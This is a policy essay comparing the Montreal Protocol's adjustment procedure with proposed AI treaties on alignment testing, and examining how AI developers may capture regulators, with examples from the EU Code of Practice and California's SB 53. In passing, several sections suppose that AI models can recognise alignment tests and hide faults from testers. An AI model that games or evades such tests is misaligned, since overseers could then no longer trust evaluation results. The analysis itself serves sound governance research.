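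Electronics companies, for example, used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and many at first thought they could not replace it. Engineers from companies such as Northern Telecom and AT&T tested alternatives, including water-based cleaning and soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary. Because they ran the production lines themselves, they could tell the committee on solvents which alternatives worked, and other companies could adopt them. In fire protection, experts concluded that recycled halon from existing equipment could cover the remaining essential needs. The parties then moved the end of halon production in richer countries from 2000 to 1994.

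Edward Parson defends this arrangement in his history of the treaty, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He argues that the panels gave governments credible technical advice because they drew on industry's knowledge but kept to practical questions about alternatives. Companies took part willingly because their engineers learned from one another and solved problems the companies would soon have to solve anyway.

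Critics reply that industry experts may prefer the substitutes their employers can sell. Greenpeace objected to replacing CFCs with HCFCs and HFCs, and in the early 1990s it helped to develop a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons. The protocol later controlled both HCFCs and HFCs, which suggests that Greenpeace had a point. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), Brian Gareau criticises the slow phase-out of methyl bromide, which he attributes partly to the protection of American strawberry growers. No single replacement worked as well on every crop and soil, so the experts' judgement about what was economically feasible mattered a great deal.

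The panels seem to have worked best when they included large users of a chemical who had no stake in selling it and wanted a replacement that worked. A panel on alignment tests could recruit engineers from banks, hospitals and other big customers of AI developers. They would know less about training models than the developers' staff, but have a stronger interest in learning that a model was unreliable.

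### Essential and critical uses

A complete ban is easier to accept if it has exceptions for uses that nobody can yet replace. For most of the chemicals, the parties can approve "essential" uses. To qualify, a use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. The best-known example is asthma inhalers, which kept using CFCs for years after 1996 while manufacturers developed and tested CFC-free inhalers.

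Methyl bromide, which farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting, has a separate exemption for "critical" uses. This exemption also depends on whether losing the chemical would seriously disrupt a market. In 1995 the parties set an end date of 2010 for richer countries, and in 1997 they moved it up to 2005. Judge Randolph (2006) recounts in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* how the American exemption for 2005 went through these steps.

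| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| May 2002 | The EPA invited users to apply |
| February 2003 | After its biologists and economists had reviewed the applications, the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses |
| During 2003 | The treaty's methyl bromide committee and technology panel assessed the request |
| November 2003 | The parties failed to agree |
| March 2004 | At an extraordinary meeting, the parties approved 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported and the rest had to come from stocks |
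| December 2004 | The EPA issued the American rule |

In the first year of the ban, exemptions allowed the United States a new supply of methyl bromide equal to about 30% of its 1991 consumption, the same as the limit for the two previous years. But each exemption covered a limited period, and users had to justify it again to renew it. The last American exemption, for 2016, was for about 235 tonnes.

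An AI treaty could likewise grant one-year exemptions to developers that cannot run a newly required alignment test on a particular kind of model, after outside experts assess what the developers would do instead.

### NRDC v. EPA

The parties attached conditions to these exemptions. A country was supposed to allow new production only after taking every technically and economically feasible step to reduce the exempted use, and only if existing stocks were insufficient. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for ignoring the conditions. The EPA had permitted the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting all the available stocks, although the record suggested that the national stockpile was at least as large as the total approved use. It also let other users draw on the stocks. The companies that produced and imported all of the country's methyl bromide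 joined the case on the EPA's side, according to their law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding.

In August 2006 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the EPA without deciding whether the agency had kept to the parties' conditions. The court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, so a federal court could not enforce them. The treaty had only said that the parties would agree on critical uses later, so their decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting its words. Judge Randolph gave the example of countries that sign a fuel-saving treaty and later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, he reasoned, would think the later agreement had changed American law. The court treated the decisions as political commitments, to be enforced through negotiation.

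The court added that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because either Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or the treaty would have changed without the Senate's consent. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that this suggestion attracted most of the early attention. But the court did not need to settle these questions, and *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), a case note from the American Journal of International Law, classes the remarks as dicta, which do not bind later courts.

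Adjustments have a stronger position in American law. The Protocol states that they "shall be binding on all Parties", and Congress included them in its definition of the Protocol when it wrote the treaty into the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Act also requires the EPA to speed up its own phase-out if the parties speed up theirs. After the Copenhagen meeting, the EPA published the faster CFC schedule in December 1993, three weeks before the first new limit applied. Companies therefore had to obey an ordinary American regulation, which courts could enforce.

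Both sides in the NRDC case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether adjustments are enforceable. Its constitutional concern could extend to adjustments, since the Senate does not approve them either. Congress can also refuse to follow future adjustments. In 1998 it ordered the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later chosen an earlier phaseout date, the EPA could not have relied on that order to adopt it.

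An international body's updates to a list of accepted alignment tests would probably not bind American developers on their own. Congress would have to direct an agency to write matching rules by a deadline, and let outsiders sue if it did not. Even then, a court would want proof of harm to the challengers. The NRDC could show harm because scientists had a model linking tonnes of methyl bromide to cases of skin cancer. The EPA estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of about 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court could infer that two to four of them would fall ill. Nobody can make a similar calculation when a developer skips a test on an AI model.

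### Proposals for AI treaties

Several proposals for international agreements on AI share features with the Protocol. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments first agree on broad aims and then add protocols on particular problems. They think this would speed up cooperation, because countries could begin before settling the details. Governments dealt with ozone in the same order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

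*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries whose AI regulation met international standards. To enforce these standards, governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is based mainly on international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance, but its trade restrictions would work much like the Montreal Protocol's. They would be harder to apply, because customs officers can test a cylinder for CFCs but cannot tell by inspecting a shipment of shoes whether AI from an uncertified country helped to design them.

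*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) goes much further. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely. The coalition would limit the computation used in training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that new development methods could make the agreement less effective, so such an agreement would need a way to tighten its limits quickly.

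### Whether the procedure would work for alignment

The Protocol's parties had quantities they could measure, a fairly small number of producers, and substitutes that leading firms could sell. The first two conditions partly hold for training compute, but alignment has no agreed measure or substitute.

| | CFCs | Training compute | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Tonnes, weighted by effect on ozone | Floating-point operations | None agreed |
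| Check on what producers report | Air samples | Records of chips and their use | Tests that a model may recognise |
| Producers | A few large chemical companies made most of them | A few large developers at the frontier | The same developers |
| Substitute | Other chemicals and processes | More efficient training, which leaves the danger in place | No accepted way to build an equally capable model that is known to be safe |

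Governments report their own production figures, so independent air measurements are a valuable check. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues used such measurements to show that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. A misaligned model leaves no comparable trace for outsiders to measure, so if a developer reported good results from a weak test, other governments might not find out until the model caused harm.

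The adjustment procedure would suit compute fairly well if the parties could change the weight given to each operation, as they can change a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. Suppose a treaty counted each operation as one unit at first, and the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year. After two years, each operation should count as nine units. But an adjustment takes about 13 and a half months from proposal to effect, during which the right weight would grow by a factor of 3.4. The parties could avoid most of this lag by adopting a schedule of rising weights in advance and using later adjustments only to correct it, much as they did with the dates for CFCs.

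Parties to an AI agreement could not adopt such a schedule for misalignment, because no developer can say how misaligned its models were last year. Governments could promise to halve their CFC use by 1995 because they knew how much they had used in 1986. The parties to an AI agreement could instead adjust details of the duty to test, such as the minimum detection rate or how often developers must repeat the tests. They would argue much more about whether a test measured anything real than the Montreal parties did about whether methyl bromide's weight should be 0.6 or 0.7.

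The lack of a substitute would also make agreement harder. Refrigerators made without CFCs could still keep food cold, and companies could earn money by making the new coolants. If a treaty forbade the release of a model that failed an alignment test, its developer might have nothing equally capable to sell, and governments would hesitate to give up a military or economic advantage. Paying poorer countries' compliance costs, as the ozone fund does, would not solve this problem, because the richest countries would have the most to lose.

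An AI treaty could still borrow the division between adjustments and amendments. Governments would ratify the duty to test, the consequence of failing and the kinds of danger covered. They could adjust the compute weights, the list of accepted tests and the required error rates without ratification, after a yearly assessment instead of one every four years. The treaty could label each accepted test "transitional", as the Protocol once labelled HCFCs, so that developers would expect to replace it. A 13-month procedure would be too slow to withdraw a test that models had learned to recognise, so the treaty would need to let its expert panel suspend a test at once, subject to a vote at the parties' next meeting.

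## How regulated firms can shape an update, and what limits them

The Montreal Protocol's parties set their deadlines for phasing out chemicals with help from engineers whose employers made or used them. An AI regulator will also need developers' knowledge to update an alignment duty, and developers will use that chance to argue for the duty they prefer. Some of their influence will improve the rules, but it becomes regulatory capture when firms use it to make the rules worse for the public.

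### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should show:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could prove the claim wrong
- a shift in policy away from that and towards what the industry wanted
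- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

The fact that a rule suits the firms it covers does not prove that they improperly influenced it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars long treated this as a favour to existing stations. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the same decision.

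Suppose a regulator drops a proposed test for hidden misalignment after meeting developers. This was ordinary consultation if the developers had shown that the test wrongly flagged half of all aligned models, and outside testers got the same result. But if validators had found the test accurate, and the meeting records contain only complaints about cost, there is a case that the developers captured the regulator.

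The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that capture has not been fully proven even in their best candidate, American airline regulation before the late 1970s. Their standard is sensible for accusing a regulator, but a legislature can guard against capture without first proving it has happened.

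Capture also varies in degree. Suppose a duty has public benefits worth 100 and costs of 60. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 25, the duty is still worth having, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If influence reduces them by 50, the public would be better off if the duty were removed or replaced, and the capture is strong.

Economists in the 1970s worried mainly about firms that used regulation to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to weaken rules, which they call corrosive capture, is probably more common now.

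### Control of information

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms they regulate. Officials who recognise how little they know ask for help from companies that have a stake in the answer.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is an early study of industry influence on AI policy, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mostly that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and 9 the management of information. The interviews recorded a small group's impressions before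 most of the laws in question took effect, and did not measure how much any company changed a rule.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American federal consultations about AI and used language models to extract every source the comments cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference.

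The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding public consultations with technical evidence. However, it does not cover private meetings, and it counts citations, whereas a developer's most valuable information about alignment is probably unpublished. For example, a company that knows its models can recognise a certain test can influence a regulator by withholding that finding.

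Relying on such information does not prove capture either. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty showing that in complex fields, even a regulator devoted to the public may have to accept terms that favour the industry, because it cannot write workable rules without the industry's knowledge. The remedy in that case is to give the regulator other sources of knowledge.

### Access to the drafting of the EU Code

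The AI Act's Code of Practice is the best-documented case of developers helping to write their own safety rules. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that opposes corporate lobbying published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on insider interviews and lobbying papers. According to the investigation, the companies the Code would cover were invited to special workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited.

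About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said the organisations never received the promised minutes. At the larger meetings, they submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves to speak. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

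The European Commission denied the charge. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could contribute through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with holding workshops only for providers. But there was a reasonable case for these workshops, because developers knew best whether a proposed measure was feasible. One policy researcher whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed saw the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

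That June, Nemitz and Oueslati also alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, but the article is an opinion piece and does not document the claim. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), others praised the process as inclusive, though some of them thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

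Access matters less than its effect on the text. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The same draft softened several copyright duties. For example, developers no longer had to check data they obtained from others, only to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about it.

This satisfies part of Carpenter and Moss' test, because the companies acted and the policy changed in their favor. It is less clear that they caused the change. The drafters may have decided independently that discrimination was a poor fit for a chapter about the most capable models, and the US government was also pressing for a lighter Code at the time.

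The evidence is even weaker for the parts of the Code about alignment. Loss of human oversight remained one of the risks that signatories with systemic-risk models must assess. A source at a non-profit told the investigators that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules.

Signatories have kept a regular channel to the regulator since then. They set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to promote consistent application of the Code, according to the European Commission. The taskforce discussed safety and copyright measures at its fourth meeting, in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Office can issue guidance on what the Code's terms mean, so a detailed public record of these meetings would help outsiders see whether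 a change in guidance followed a developer's request and what evidence the developer gave.

Public-interest groups also have few representatives on the committees that write technical standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that only 9% of the members of the EU's AI standards committee came from civil society.

### Staffing, delay and pressure to loosen

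The Commission also hired consultants to support the drafting of the Code. One of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants did not decide the Code's content, but a careless or slanted summary could keep a good argument from reaching the people who did.

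The prospect of a job in the industry may influence a regulator's staff. In a 2018 study of the US patent office, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them. Officials who review safety cases would be in a similar position, making technical judgements about a handful of possible employers. Staff can also come to see problems as the industry does without wanting anything in return, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. The conflict-of-interest rules for expert panels do little about either problem among permanent staff.

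A company that benefits from the present rule can often keep it in place by asking for more study. Tran and colleagues suggest that industry calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence businesses cited. Such a motive is hard to prove, because a request for better evidence about an alignment test may be reasonable. A regulator could ask anyone making such a request which finding would settle the question and how long the work would take. It could then adopt the test on a fixed date unless the finding counted against it.

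Voluntary codes also let companies apply pressure by refusing to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that officials had begun to treat signatures as the measure of success, which let companies trade them for weaker wording. The Commission's bargaining position was stronger than this suggests, because it could give the Code general validity throughout the EU by an implementing act, whether or not the companies agreed. Nemitz and Oueslati also point out that firms often call a rule impossible and then comply. Google once said it could not handle requests to delete personal information from its services, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

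Companies can also try to delay or reopen the law itself. According to the privacy association IAPP, technology businesses were pressing the Commission in July 2025 to postpone enforcement of the AI Act, which the Commission ruled out at the time. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's 2025 proposals to amend EU digital law with the positions of large technology companies. A close match justifies further investigation but does not show that the companies persuaded the Commission, because several governments also wanted lighter AI rules for their own firms, as in the dispute over the compute threshold. The evidence of influence is clearer in California, where a legislative committee recorded that lawmakers, to address opponents' concerns, removed the power to update SB 53's definitions.

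### Duties whose content the firm writes

If the law lets a developer write its own duty, the developer can shape that duty without influencing the regulator. California's SB 53 holds large developers to risk frameworks that they write themselves. Each framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, and which criteria trigger an update. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill sets no particular standards for any of these elements.

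The law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable without requiring it to promise much. A developer that commits to testing for misalignment every week breaks the law if it skips a week, but it has little to fear if it commits only to "periodic" testing. Because each specific promise adds legal risk, a cautious company lawyer will recommend vague ones.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. A court might not accept that reading, but a company that writes the rules it must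 follow has a good chance of finding an ambiguity it can use in its defense.

Companies can also lower their own standards, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes its safety goals in roadmaps and describes its models' dangers in regular risk reports.

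Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that the science of evaluation had not produced the clear answers its old thresholds depended on, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *TIME* that the change was understandable but worrying. He feared that without a fixed point at which work had to stop, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

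The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so the rewrite did not by itself change a legal duty. But SB 53 would let the company change that framework in the same way, without any official's approval, if it published the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's reasons may be sound, but they support a rule that binds every company. Where each company fears falling behind the others, each can justify weakening its own framework, and the law then enforces only the weakened versions.

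A modest amendment could prevent some of this. A company could tighten its framework immediately, but a weaker version would take effect only after, say, 90 days, and only for models whose training began after that version was published. During the waiting period, the state could ask an outside evaluator whether the change left a known danger unaddressed. Small corrections could take effect sooner if the evaluator agreed.

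### Why a firm may hide a better method

Even an honest regulator can discourage progress if it responds by raising its requirements. In 1980 the economist Martin Weitzman analysed what happens when a planner raises next year's target for any manager who beats this year's. The manager has a reason to hold back, because good results now make next year's target harder to meet. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it applies to any alignment duty that tightens when a developer shows that more is possible.

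Suppose a new method for detecting misalignment costs a developer $10 million and brings in $14 million from customers who want safer models. The developer has to show the method to win those customers, and the regulator then makes it compulsory as part of a tighter duty that costs the developer another $9 million.

| | Withhold | Disclose | Disclose and license to rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
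| Income from customers | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Licence fees | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Cost of the method | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Cost of the tighter duty | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Result | 0 | −5 | 1 |

Without licence fees, the developer loses 5 by disclosing the method and is better off abandoning it. If rivals must pay 6 to use it, the developer gains 1 and has a reason to support the tighter duty. If the developer could earn the 14 while keeping the method secret, it would make 4, so disclosure would be more profitable only if the fees exceeded 9.

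The developer must also consider whether someone else will publish a similar method. If the chance of this is q, and the duty would then tighten at the same cost of 9, withholding costs the developer 9q on average. Disclosure without licence fees costs 5, so it is the better choice once q exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Research outside the companies therefore weakens the ratchet effect even before it produces results, because the chance that someone will publish a method raises the expected cost of withholding one.

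DuPont's response to CFC regulation shows how a market for substitutes can change a company's position on regulation. The company made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and looked for substitutes in the 1970s, but it cut back the work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost more, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits and resumed its research. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company expected to profit from regulation, because limits would create demand for new chemicals it was well placed to supply.

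Profit only partly explains DuPont's change of position. In early March 1988, its chairman refused a request from senators to stop making CFCs. The company promised a phase-out later that month, after a major scientific review found ozone losses over populated regions. Still, having substitutes to sell made it easier for a company to accept the science.

Alignment methods are harder to sell than coolants because researchers publish many of them freely and a developer may not want to reveal details of its training to a rival. But developers gain reputation and recruits from publishing safety research, which can offset part of the burden of a tighter duty. Nobody seems to have documented a case of an AI company withholding an alignment method to avoid regulation, though a company that did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

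A legislature could reduce the incentive to hide progress by letting the company that discloses a better method stay under the old duty for an extra year, as long as the old test still works. It could also pay the company a prize. In the example, either reward would need to be worth more than 5 to the developer.

### Making developers share what they know

Compulsory disclosure stops a firm from choosing which results the regulator sees. Drug regulation provides good evidence that this matters. American companies had to register their antidepressant trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, whether or not they published them. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with the medical journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of these. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and presented 11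 as if the result had been positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

An alignment duty could similarly require developers to register each major test before running it and to report the result whatever it was. SB 53 requires much less. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects some safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger, although legislators removed contractors from that protection when they narrowed the bill. Neither provision would reveal that a company had a better test and was not using it.

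Disclosure alone cannot solve the ratchet problem. If the developer in the example knew it would have to reveal the method, it might never spend the 10 to develop it. Compulsory disclosure works best for test results and known failures. For new methods, the law also needs to preserve a reward for developing them.

Public research funding gives regulators a source of methods that no developer controls. This matters because funding can be linked to findings: a 2017 review for the Cochrane medical research network found that studies funded by drug and device companies reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Public money would not make academics fully independent if they still relied on companies for data, computing or future jobs. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could reduce their reliance on companies for computing. But building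 it depends on money from the legislature, and researchers would still need access to frontier models.

The strongest evidence on outside testing comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but 59% actually did. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they visited then reduced their pollution.

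An AI regulator could copy this arrangement almost exactly by charging developers a fee, assigning the testers itself and rechecking a sample of their results. This would fix the main weakness of California's new verification law, under which developers choose and pay their verifiers. Random assignment may have to wait because there are few qualified alignment testers. The rechecks would also be less conclusive than in Gujarat, because two testers can both miss a fault that a model hides.

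### Who can start an update, and who must explain it

If only one body can propose a stricter duty, developers need to persuade or delay only that body. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that dividing responsibility among regulators makes collusion harder, since each regulator has only part of the information and a firm must reach an agreement with all of them. Moss and Carpenter warn that this can backfire in a complex field, because several small agencies may each know too little and rely more on industry for help.

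A legislature can avoid this by keeping the expertise in one place and giving others only the right to start a review. American law already lets anyone petition a federal agency for a new rule. In 1999 a group of environmental organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, but the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that it had to justify its answer under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA found that these gases endangered the public. The petition succeeded despite the agency's opposition, but it took ten years, which is far too slow for alignment tests. A law would need to require the regulator to answer within a few months and to limit who can file, perhaps to national regulators, the scientific panel and accredited research groups.

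When a regulator publishes its reasons, outsiders can more easily see whose evidence it relied on. The legal scholar Steven Croley has argued that public notice and comment gives journalists and small organisations some of the knowledge that well-connected companies would have anyway. But an agency can answer comments without taking them seriously. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. That figure is ambiguous because it includes industry requests that agencies rightly rejected.

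Reasons are most useful when someone has the power to question them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports that the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained about the Code of Practice. The complaint was that the Code seemed to excuse developers from recording energy use in some circumstances, although the AI Act required it. A code could weaken a duty to test for misalignment in the same way. The Ombudsman can demand an explanation and publish it, but cannot change the Code. A court can strike down a badly reasoned rule, but only after the regulator has adopted it and someone with the right to sue has brought a case.

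### A seat for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more direct check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted public-interest groups to receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with firms, and have the same right as the regulator to take firms to court. A firm that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. Rival groups could compete for the group's role to keep it honest.

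The drafting of the EU Code shows why they insisted on all of these rights. Hundreds of organisations took part, but they lacked the developers' information and did not attend the meetings between developers and drafters. One participant said that large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. Putting those groups on a mailing list does little to offset this advantage.

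Moss and Carpenter summarise research by Daniel Schwarcz, who found that consumer representatives are more effective when they have a clear common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy. A common purpose may be harder to achieve in AI, because groups concerned with copyright, discrimination and loss of control all claim to speak for the public and may want the regulator to spend its limited time on different things. For an alignment duty, a legislature could reserve one or two funded seats for organisations with technical staff and let them read test results under a duty of confidentiality. Developers could object to a particular representative's conflicts of interest, but not to the existence of the seat.

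A group given a seat in the update process may be captured by its donors, or may care so much about one danger that it opposes a sensible compromise. The seat should therefore give the group the right to see the relevant information, speak in the discussions and sue, but not to veto the update.

### Rules that shut out smaller rivals

A large developer may sometimes want a stricter duty. If outside testing costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on testing, while a company with $20 million spends 25%. The large company might support the requirement for good reasons and still benefit if the cost drives out a smaller competitor.

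*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this is probably not the main danger, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak regulation. Carpenter and Moss advise the same caution here as with other kinds of capture. After US limits on cotton dust took effect, large textile firms that had already paid to comply stopped asking for changes, and one economist concluded that they valued the barrier to newcomers. But firms may also leave a rule alone because the public supports it or because it is hard to change.

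Licence fees can encourage a developer to disclose a better method, but they can also become a barrier. In 1991 California adopted standards for cleaner petrol with the help of research by the oil company Unocal. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Unocal told state officials that its research was not proprietary while seeking patents on the same kinds of fuel. It later sued other refiners, and a jury awarded it 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon. When Chevron bought Unocal in 2005, the two firms agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

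When a company offers an alignment regulator a test, the regulator should therefore first ask the company to declare its patents and financial interests. If the regulator makes the test compulsory, it could cap the fee and set a lower rate for small developers. In the ratchet example, total fees slightly above 5 would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

Exempting small companies altogether would protect competition, but a small company can train a dangerous model. It would be safer to keep the duty and subsidise the testing, or to let small companies use a public laboratory. The regulator can also compare what each proposed change would cost companies of different sizes with how many more faulty models it would catch. It should be suspicious of a stricter test that doubles the cost for small companies but catches hardly any more faulty models, especially if the largest developers proposed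 it.
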